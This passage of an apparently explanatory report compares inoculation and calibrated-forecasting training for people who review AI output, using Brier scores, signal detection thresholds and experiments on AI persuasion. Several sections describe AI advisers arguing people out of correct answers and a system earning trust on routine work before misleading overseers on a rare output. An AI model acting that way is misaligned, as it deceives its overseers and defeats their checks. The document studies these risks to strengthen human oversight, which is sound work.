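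Participants in the playbook experiment only had to rate each claim, while a reviewer has to decide what to do with it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong AI recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They would have counted as good judges by the playbook experiment's standard. They may have had doubts but no easy way to confirm them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

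Suspicion becomes more useful if the reviewer can pass a doubtful output to a specialist in the subject. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs are misleading, and that the specialist has time to check 100 and judges each correctly. The table shows how many misleading outputs the specialist would find, depending on who chose the 100.

| How the 100 outputs are chosen | Misleading outputs found |
|---|---|
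| At random | 5 |
| By a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 | 10 |
| By the same reviewer after a briefing that adds 0.2 | 13 |
| By a reviewer with a d′ of 1.10 | 20 |

The mainstream judges had a d′ of about 0.5 when their adviser contradicted them, and the untrained reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.10. The gain of 0.2 in d′ roughly corresponds to the rise in area under the ROC curve that Guo and colleagues found, from 0.76 to 0.80, though that result was not robust. No sound output is rejected in this example, because the specialist approves any that the reviewer doubted by mistake. The briefing helps the reviewer find three more errors, while a reviewer who started with better judgement would find ten more. Where an employer has the choice, hiring or assigning people who know the subject looks more valuable than briefing people who do not.

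For the most advanced work, there may be no specialist who can settle the question. A second AI system could supply the objections that the reviewer doesn't know enough to raise, as the debaters did for the judges in the COVID-19 experiment. Those judges still got three in ten claims wrong after a debate, even though published research could answer the questions. Their answers improved by about the same amount whatever they had believed beforehand, which makes debate more suitable than a briefing for overseers who know too little to follow up their own doubts.

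## Training in calibrated forecasting

A reviewer who cannot check a claim still has to decide how much to trust it. Forecasting courses teach people to do this by stating their confidence as a probability, finding out what happened and adjusting. The goal is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims a person calls 80% likely turn out to be true.

Training in calibrated forecasting might protect people against persuasion even if it never mentions the subject. A reviewer who knows how often they have been wrong when they felt sure has a reason to be careful when they feel convinced.

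### Scoring confidence

The usual measure is the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a reviewer's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the answer is wrong, a reviewer who was 90% confident scores 0.81 and one who was 60% confident scores 0.36. If it is right, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Raising confidence from 60% to 90% therefore improves the score by 0.15 when the answer is right and worsens it by 0.45 when the answer is wrong.

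People get the best (lowest) average score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is q and a person states p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends only on how uncertain the question is, so the person can improve only by bringing p closer to q. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time will average 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.25 by stating 90%.

A low score does not prove that a reviewer is useful. In the earlier invented example, one output in twenty was misleading. A reviewer who gave every output a 5% chance of being misleading would be perfectly calibrated and would average 0.0475, but would never identify a misleading one. Researchers therefore also measure resolution, or how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. For a reviewer, this is close to discrimination. An employer should compare reviewers'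 scores with 0.0475, since anyone can get that score without reading the outputs.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could change their probabilities until the question closed.

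The researchers randomly assigned people to take a short course or no course. The probability course taught them to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and to average estimates from sources such as polls, models and expert panels. It also warned them about overconfidence and ignoring base rates. In the first year, other volunteers took a course on imagining possible futures, which taught them to use decision trees and not to predict too much change. Each course took about 45 minutes. Both improved accuracy, and the probability course worked better.

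The table shows average scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

| When people made the forecast | Year 1, no course | Year 1, probability course | Year 2, no course | Year 2, probability course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
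| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In each of the tournament's four years, people who took the probability course scored modestly better than people who took no course, by between 6% and 12%.

Mellers and colleagues were impressed that 45 minutes of training helped forecasters over two periods of eight to ten months. But the forecasters could reread the course at any time, and they kept forecasting and seeing their scores. A reviewer who took the course once and then worked without seeing scores might lose the benefit much sooner.

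The course improved both calibration and resolution, with stronger statistical evidence for resolution. This is encouraging, because a course that only made people less confident would not have improved resolution. However, forecasters had weeks to look things up, so some of the gain may have come from better research. A reviewer with ten minutes per output has less room to improve that way.

A sensible forecast can also score badly. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained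 people working alone. The same can happen to reviewers when a rare error occurs, so an employer should not judge their calibration by a single miss.

### Practice, selection and new subjects

Practice seems to explain part of the benefit. In the first year, trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often than untrained ones, and this accounted for some of their advantage. The pattern was weaker in the third year and absent in the second and fourth. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself. The researchers did not assign anyone to practise more, so the people who revised most may have been keener.

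In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled each explanation with the lessons they had used. Forecasts that drew on similar past cases were more accurate, but those that drew on lessons in political science were not. The equivalent for a code reviewer would be to ask, before reading the system's case for a change, how often its changes to this kind of program have failed.

Selection was associated with a much larger difference in accuracy than training was. After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year, their scores averaged 0.19 on forecasts made in the middle of the period a question was open, compared with 0.28 for trained people in ordinary teams.

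*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that, two years in a row, superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, which suggests that they had not only been lucky. But they also had excellent teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Because all of the top performers joined elite teams, the comparison cannot separate the effect of their ability from the effects of their teammates and effort. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* also links accuracy to intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, none of which a 45-minute course is likely to change much.

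It is less clear how far calibration carries over from one field to another. Mellers and colleagues cite weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors as well calibrated, but each group had received repeated, unambiguous feedback in its own field. The tournament's questions ranged from elections to military conflicts, so its lessons worked on more than one topic. But all the questions were about world events, and a person who is well calibrated about elections could still be overconfident about code.

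### What a convincing argument is worth

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an AI system's answer is right, because nine in ten of its past answers to similar questions were right. The system then gives a convincing argument for the answer. Whether the reviewer should become more confident depends on how often the system argues just as convincingly for wrong answers.

Suppose a reviewer knows that 900 of an AI system's 1,000 answers are right, and so starts out 90% confident in any one of them. If the system argues equally well for right and wrong answers, its arguments are not evidence either way, and the reviewer should stay at 90%. If convincing arguments accompany 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the reviewer will see 720 convincing arguments for right answers and 40 for wrong ones. The reviewer should then be about 95% confident in an answer that comes with a convincing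 argument, since 720 of those 760 answers are right.

The general rule uses odds:

odds after the argument = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing argument ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

In this example, a convincing argument raises the odds that an answer is right from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. An unconvincing argument would change the odds more. The system gives unconvincing arguments for 180 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so a reviewer who reads one should lower the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

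These differences affect what the reviewer does next. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error if there is one, and a missed error wastes five hours of work. A reviewer who is 95% confident that there is no error should do the check, because skipping it would lose 15 minutes on average. A reviewer whose confidence had risen to 99% because of the argument would expect to lose only three minutes, and would skip the check.

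In real conversations, a convincing argument may be much weaker evidence than in this example. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most conversations the adviser was a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When it disagreed with people and they could not tell from its track record whether it was right, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% if it was arguing for the wrong one. If we treat persuasion as the sign of a convincing argument, the ratio is 1.14, which would raise a reviewer's confidence from 90% to only 91%.

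The ratio also depended on what people knew. According to the statistical model, people who were 90% confident in their own answer gave it up 77% of the time if it was wrong and 60% if it was right. For people who were 50% confident, the figures were 83% and 82%. For a reviewer who knows little about a subject, finding an argument convincing is therefore almost no evidence that it is correct.

People did not allow for this. In the first experiment, the last conversation concerned a question the participant had felt very unsure about. During it, average confidence rose from 21 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Calibration training aims to correct this kind of overconfidence.

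AI systems can mislead people about forecasts too. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz that included forecasting questions. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. The quiz-takers were members of the public, so the experiment did not test whether trained forecasters would have done better.

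Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This ratio of almost two could come entirely from what they already knew, so it doesn't show that Claude's arguments were as informative as those in the invented example. People working alone chose right answers over wrong ones by 70% to 30%, a ratio of more than two. A reviewer whose 90% estimate already includes their own knowledge would count that knowledge twice if they adjusted the estimate because an argument agreed with it.

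### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

If calibration protects people against bad arguments but leaves them open to good ones, skilled forecasters should change their views when the arguments warrant it. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a rough test of this. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and threats to human survival. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Yet the two groups hardly converged, and the experts remained more worried than the superforecasters.

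This could be stubbornness or resistance to weak arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives some evidence from the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers.

The superforecasters' predictions about AI would have been more accurate if they had listened to the experts. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for experts.

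On climate technology, listening to the experts would have made the superforecasters less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so neither had a general reason to defer to the other.

Comparing individuals with the whole group gives better evidence of stubbornness. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, so most participants, whichever group they belonged to, would have gained by moving towards that median. Participants also failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, which suggests that even skilled forecasters can give too little weight to base rates.

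These results don't settle who was right about the long-run risks. People's accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on those risks. The tournament also had no comparison group of untrained people facing the same arguments, and those arguments came from other participants rather than from an AI system trying to mislead them. A closer test for overseers would show trained and untrained people AI arguments for both right and wrong answers, then score the probabilities they assign to those answers.

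### Feedback for people who take AI advice

Forecasters learn by finding out what happened, and experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people who take AI advice need such feedback too. In the third experiment, 420 students either discussed questions with an AI adviser or saw a one-line hint. The adviser was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four, and half of the students learned the right answer after each one. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

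| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students who had seen it fail became much harder to persuade.

But students who had seen the adviser succeed were misled at a rate of 67%, compared with 38% for those who had no feedback. Because they had learned to trust it, the adviser could talk them out of a right answer. This is a serious problem for overseers, because an AI system could do honest work on hundreds of routine tasks and mislead them on the one that matters. Employers could keep separate records for different kinds of task, so that a system's success at fixing typing errors does not count as evidence about its security advice. But these records would not help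 if the system behaved differently on only a few outputs.

Feedback can also change what people believe without changing what they do. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them on a question they felt unsure about. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this from two other failures, in which feedback changes people's beliefs about the AI too little or not at all. An employer who only asked reviewers how much they trusted a system would miss cases where their beliefs had changed but their behavior hadn't, so it is better to measure what they accept.

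Learning the right answers does not necessarily make people well calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which outcome feedback alone did not improve calibration. Successful training has usually combined instruction with personal feedback on how a person's confidence compares with their results. Measuring one person's calibration often takes 100 or more judgements.

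The same paper reports an experiment on whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI system. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They first practised with the right answers, then saw the predictions of an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

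Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration part of their Brier score, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They did not get better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, and seem to have made all their answers less confident instead of learning which cells were hard. This would help a reviewer who is too sure of everything, but not in deciding which outputs to check.

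The test came in the same session as the training, so the improvement may not last. It may even reverse at work. The paper cites a study in which people's confidence moved towards that of the AI they were working with, which made overconfident people worse. A reviewer could gradually lose the benefit of a good course by working every day with a system that always sounds certain.

### When the outcome comes late or never

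The main objection to calibration training is that people need to learn the outcomes of their forecasts promptly, which may not be possible in difficult review work. The questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for an average of 102 days. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and nobody may ever find out whether a rejected research proposal would have worked. Jones and colleagues add that real outcomes often have several causes, so a failed business decision does not prove that the AI's advice was bad.

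Employers can respond by planting practice items with known answers, as they might already do to keep reviewers alert, but measuring calibration takes far more items. If a reviewer is right about 90% of the time when they say "90%", an estimate of that rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points after 20 such judgements and three points after 100. At one planted item a week, a reviewer would need almost two years to reach 100, even if they said "90%" every time.

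Starting with a block of practice would be quicker. At five minutes each, 100 items would take a little over eight hours, which an employer could spread over two weeks. The reviewer would state a probability for each item, see the answer, and get a summary after every 20 or so. Items planted in later work could show whether the reviewer's calibration was slipping.

Practice items could also supply the numbers for the likelihood argument. The employer could have the AI system argue for answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong, and record how often reviewers found each kind convincing. The employer would need to update these figures for every new model. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up when defending a false answer. GPT-5 never did so in the 702 conversations of the fourth experiment, but the researchers had by then removed the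 questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often.

Someone has to know the answer to each planted item, so the items can include only the kinds of error that people have already learned to find. The errors an overseer most needs to catch may be ones that nobody has recognised yet, and a reviewer who is well calibrated on the practice set could be badly overconfident about those.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the near term when a decision's results are delayed. Suppose an AI system recommends moving a company to a new database and predicts large savings over three years. The reviewer cannot score that prediction soon, but can forecast whether a trial next week will make searches at least 20% faster. If the system's argument has made the reviewer 95% sure that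 it will, and the trial fails, the reviewer gets a Brier score of 0.90 before the company has signed anything.

This works only where a short-term result helps answer the long-term question. A faster search is some evidence about costs, but a research director who wants to know whether a whole field is promising may find no test to run next week that would provide much evidence.

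## The two kinds of training compared on one review task

Inoculation aims to improve a reviewer's discrimination (d′), while forecasting training addresses base rates and confidence. An employer can extend forecasting training to cover the threshold (c), which is how sure a reviewer needs to be before accepting something. Forecasting training may also improve discrimination, as it did modestly in the Good Judgment Project.

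The difference matters because many reviewers may set the wrong threshold for accepting AI output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A lesson on manipulation seems poorly suited to correcting either problem.

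### No trial of one against the other

No published trial appears to have compared inoculation with forecasting training, or given people both. In *Rethinking misinformation through plausibility estimation and confidence calibration*, Guigon, Geay and Charpentier (2026) argue that prebunking is tied to particular tactics and needs constant updating, while calibration should help with any subject. But they leave comparing and combining the two approaches to future research, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether forecasting exercises would work against misinformation.

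Secară and Opre (2025), in *The Higher You Think of Yourself, the Harder You Fall*, give a reason for doubt. They had 395 people in Romania, mostly students, answer memory and general knowledge questions and state their confidence. Half then learned how many answers they had got wrong and how confident they had been in those answers. This feedback reduced their overconfidence on later questions, but they trusted fake health articles as much as the other group did. I read this as evidence that calibration doesn't spread easily to a new task. It doesn't settle whether forecasting courses help, because they involve far more training than this single round of feedback about memory.

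*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a combined training. In the first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 posts. After each post, half of the players learned whether it was real and which manipulation technique, if any, it used. A week later, they rated misleading posts as less reliable and true posts as more reliable than the other players did, whereas suspicion alone would have lowered both ratings.

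However, that test contained only three true posts, and everyone had already rated the same three before the game. Everyone also played the game, so the feedback might have worked just as well without it. The exercise gave praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which rewards certainty, so it was not calibration training.

### The rule for the best threshold

With no trial to go on, arithmetic can at least show what each kind of improvement would be worth. Signal detection theory gives a rule for when to reject an output:

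evidence ratio > (share sound × cost of a false alarm) / (share misleading × cost of a miss)

The evidence ratio is how many times more common the reviewer's impression is among misleading outputs than among sound ones. If a reviewer feels uneasy about 30% of misleading outputs and 10% of sound ones, unease has an evidence ratio of 3. The earlier formula for the best c comes from this rule. Peh and colleagues' version of the rule also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which are set to zero here.

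The same rule is easier to use as a probability. A reviewer should reject an output when the chance that it is misleading exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This example assumes the earlier queue of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them misleading, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. For instance, a false alarm might waste ten minutes and a miss a little over eight hours. The reviewer should then reject any output with an evidence ratio above 0.38, which corresponds to a probability above about 2% that the output is misleading. Since 5% of the outputs are misleading, the reviewer should start out intending to reject, and accept only outputs that look clearly safer than average.

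If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence ratio has to exceed 1.9 and the probability has to exceed 9% before the reviewer rejects an output, so the output has to look worse than average.

### What the mistakes would cost

The untrained reviewer misses 20 misleading outputs and wrongly rejects 190 sound ones. If each wrong rejection counts as 1 unit of loss and each miss counts as 50 at the higher stakes, the total loss is 20 × 50 + 190 = 1,190. The table repeats this calculation for other reviewers.

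| Reviewer | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,190 | 390 |
| More suspicious (75% hits, 34% false alarms) | 945 | 445 |
| d′ higher by 0.3, same threshold | 1,011 | 324 |
| Best threshold, same d′ | 791 | 380 |
| Best threshold and d′ higher by 0.3 | 679 | 320 |

When a miss counts as a loss of 50 units, correcting the threshold reduces the total loss by 399 units, more than twice as much as the gain in d′ does. When a miss counts as a loss of 10, correcting the threshold reduces the total by only 10 units, while the gain in d′ reduces it by 66. The untrained reviewer already behaves as if a miss were about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold needs little correction in the second case. Under these assumptions, the gain in d′ helps more when a miss is between about 6 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and correcting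 the threshold helps more outside that range.

Critics of *Bad News* complain that it makes people suspicious as a side effect. At the higher stakes, training that has only this effect does better than training that raises d′, but at the lower stakes it does worse than no training. Whether such an inoculation course does harm therefore depends on the stakes of the job.

Rejecting all 1,000 outputs unread would result in a loss of 950. At the higher stakes, the untrained reviewer and the one with better discrimination both lose more than that, and the suspicious reviewer loses only slightly less. An employer in this position should ask whether the AI system is worth using for the task before buying any training course.

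The table probably overstates the benefit of both kinds of training. It assumes a gain of 0.3 in d′, which is larger than most inoculation experiments suggest. A gain of 0.1 would save 61 units at the higher stakes instead of 179. The best-threshold rows assume that reviewers adopt exactly the right threshold, though a reviewer who moved only halfway to it would still bring the cost down to about 880.

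At the best threshold and the higher stakes, though, the untrained reviewer would reject about 650 of the 1,000 outputs, 600 of them sound. That is practical only if "reject" means something like "send for a second check" and somebody has time to do the checking. Better discrimination helps most here, because the extra 0.3 reduces the number of sound outputs rejected from 600 to about 470, with almost no change in the number of misses.

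### Can people learn a threshold?

No forecasting experiment has shown that its course moves reviewers to the best threshold. The Good Judgment Project's course taught people to forecast accurately, which is a different goal from limiting the harm from wrong decisions.

*"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) illustrates the difference with an experiment in which people judged whether faces were angry. Sixty-seven participants lost more points for missing an angry face than for a false alarm. Those who called faces angry more readily earned more points, although their answers were less accurate. Ranking these participants by accuracy, as an employer might rank reviewers, would have put people who earned fewer points at the top.

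Lynn and Barrett also cite research in which people adjusted their threshold to base rates more easily than to costs. According to lecture notes from NYU, people also don't combine the two in the way the formula requires. A forecasting course that teaches only one of them is therefore risky. The reviewer described earlier knew that errors were rare but treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and so accepted almost everything. At the higher stakes, that reviewer's cost would be about 2,460, more than double that of an untrained reviewer.

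Practice with Brier scores would not fix this. Suppose an output has a 5% chance of being misleading and the reviewer estimates 1%. The reviewer will accept an output that should be rejected under the rule, yet the error worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0016. The score hardly distinguishes between the low probabilities that matter for this decision. Research cited in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also found that scoring rules of this kind don't improve calibration by themselves.

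An employer could set the threshold in software instead of leaving it to the reviewer. Reviewers would rate every output from 0 to 100, and the software would send everything above a cut-off for a second check. Planted outputs with known answers would show how often reviewers give each rating to misleading and to sound outputs, which gives the evidence ratio. Half of the planted outputs could be misleading, because the ratio doesn't depend on how common errors are, provided that the mix doesn't change how reviewers rate.

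Such ratings should be useful. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* reports that people who were more confident in a specific judgement about a headline tended to be more accurate. Confidence in their general ability was a less reliable guide to accuracy, so it is better to ask reviewers how confident they are in their judgement of each output than how confident they are in their ability overall.

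Software can correct for a reviewer who is consistently too trusting, but it can't supply a distinction the reviewer never noticed. If an employer can set the threshold with software, it makes sense to spend more of the training time on discrimination, whichever course improves it.

### The two courses side by side

| | Inoculation | Forecasting training |
|---|---|---|
| What it teaches | Signs of manipulation and how to answer it | Base rates and stated probabilities; costs, if the employer adds them |
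| Feedback needed | Not essential, but it seems to help | A lot, on items with known answers |
| Durability | Often fades within days or weeks without a test or booster | Lasted for months among people who kept forecasting |
| Transfer | Good to new claims that use a taught tactic, poor to new tactics | Good across questions about world events, unknown for review work |
| Strength of evidence | Many experiments, with a dispute over discrimination | Large randomised trials of forecasting, none of reviewing AI output |
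| Likely failure against an adaptive persuader | The system avoids the taught tactics | The system earns trust on routine work and misleads on a rare output |

The durability row is less favourable to forecasting than it looks, because the forecasters kept practising. The inoculation figures also have problems. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that up to 60% of participants in one experiment by Maertens and colleagues had dropped out by day 30.

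Against an adaptive persuader, the two courses fail in different ways, so each might cover part of the other's weakness. A reviewer who tracks how often the system is wrong can know that its security advice fails one time in ten, even without recognising a new tactic. A reviewer who has learned about false urgency may pause at an urgent message even if the system has a perfect record. Neither course helps with a calmly worded false statement from a system that has never been caught lying.

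A system might also shift the reviewer's threshold directly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations. They kept the evidence the same but varied how much detail the models saw about how an assistant had supposedly reached each recommendation. The models caught almost every error however much detail they saw, but more detail made some of them reject more correct recommendations. The false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model and barely changed in two Claude models.

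These overseers were not people, and the shift was towards rejection, which wastes time but does not let errors through. Still, the result shows that an output's presentation can change an overseer's threshold without affecting discrimination. An employer should therefore remeasure reviewers' thresholds whenever the format of the AI system's reports changes.

The right threshold also changes when the AI system improves. In a model of how people take advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people benefit from accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. In the review queue, if a new version cut misleading outputs from 50 to 10 in 1,000, the evidence ratio needed for rejection at the higher stakes would rise from 0.38 to about 2. The 2% rule would stay the same, but reviewers would have to start from a 1% chance of error instead of 5%.

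### Combining them, and in what order

A combined course is a reasonable choice, though the evidence for it is fairly thin. Pennycook and colleagues found that an inoculation video and an accuracy prompt worked together but not separately, but a prompt is much less training than a forecasting course. Some players of *Bad News* grew more confident as well as more suspicious, which is another reason to add calibration training, since a reviewer who has just learned six tactics may overestimate how much those tactics reveal.

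I would teach the tactics before setting the threshold. Inoculation may itself make reviewers more suspicious, and nobody can predict by how much for a given group, so an employer who set the threshold first might have to set it again.

There is also a weak mathematical argument for this order. Lynn and Barrett stress that the best c depends on d′, because people who discriminate poorly need a more extreme threshold. At the higher stakes, the best c is −0.88 for the untrained reviewer and −0.69 after a gain of 0.3 in d′. But a reviewer who kept the first threshold after improving would have a total cost of 688, compared with 679 for one who adjusted it. Stating the rule as a probability avoids this small increase, because the 2% cut-off does not depend on d′.

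The course could start with a short block of ordinary outputs, on which reviewers state probabilities before any lesson, to give the employer a baseline. The lesson on tactics would come next, followed by a longer block of practice with feedback on the answer and the stated probability. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gives some support for practice on the AI system itself. Over repeated trials, people got better both at telling when an AI was right and at interpreting its stated confidence, even when that confidence was systematically misleading.

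The practice items should include correct outputs that look suspicious. Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements beside the errors in their test, and candidates pass only if they fix the errors and leave the true statements alone.

An employer with enough reviewers could test whether combining the two is worth the time by randomly assigning reviewers to inoculation, forecasting training, both or neither. Komissarov lists what a proper trial of inoculation for AI users would need, including a measure of how well people's trust matches the system's reliability, a delayed check on what they do at work, and a test on kinds of distortion the course left out. These would also suit a trial of forecasting training.

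Such a trial need not be much larger than a test of one course. Four groups of 20 reviewers would give about as much information on each course as two groups of 40, because half of all the reviewers would take each course. Testing whether the two courses together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects would require several times as many reviewers.
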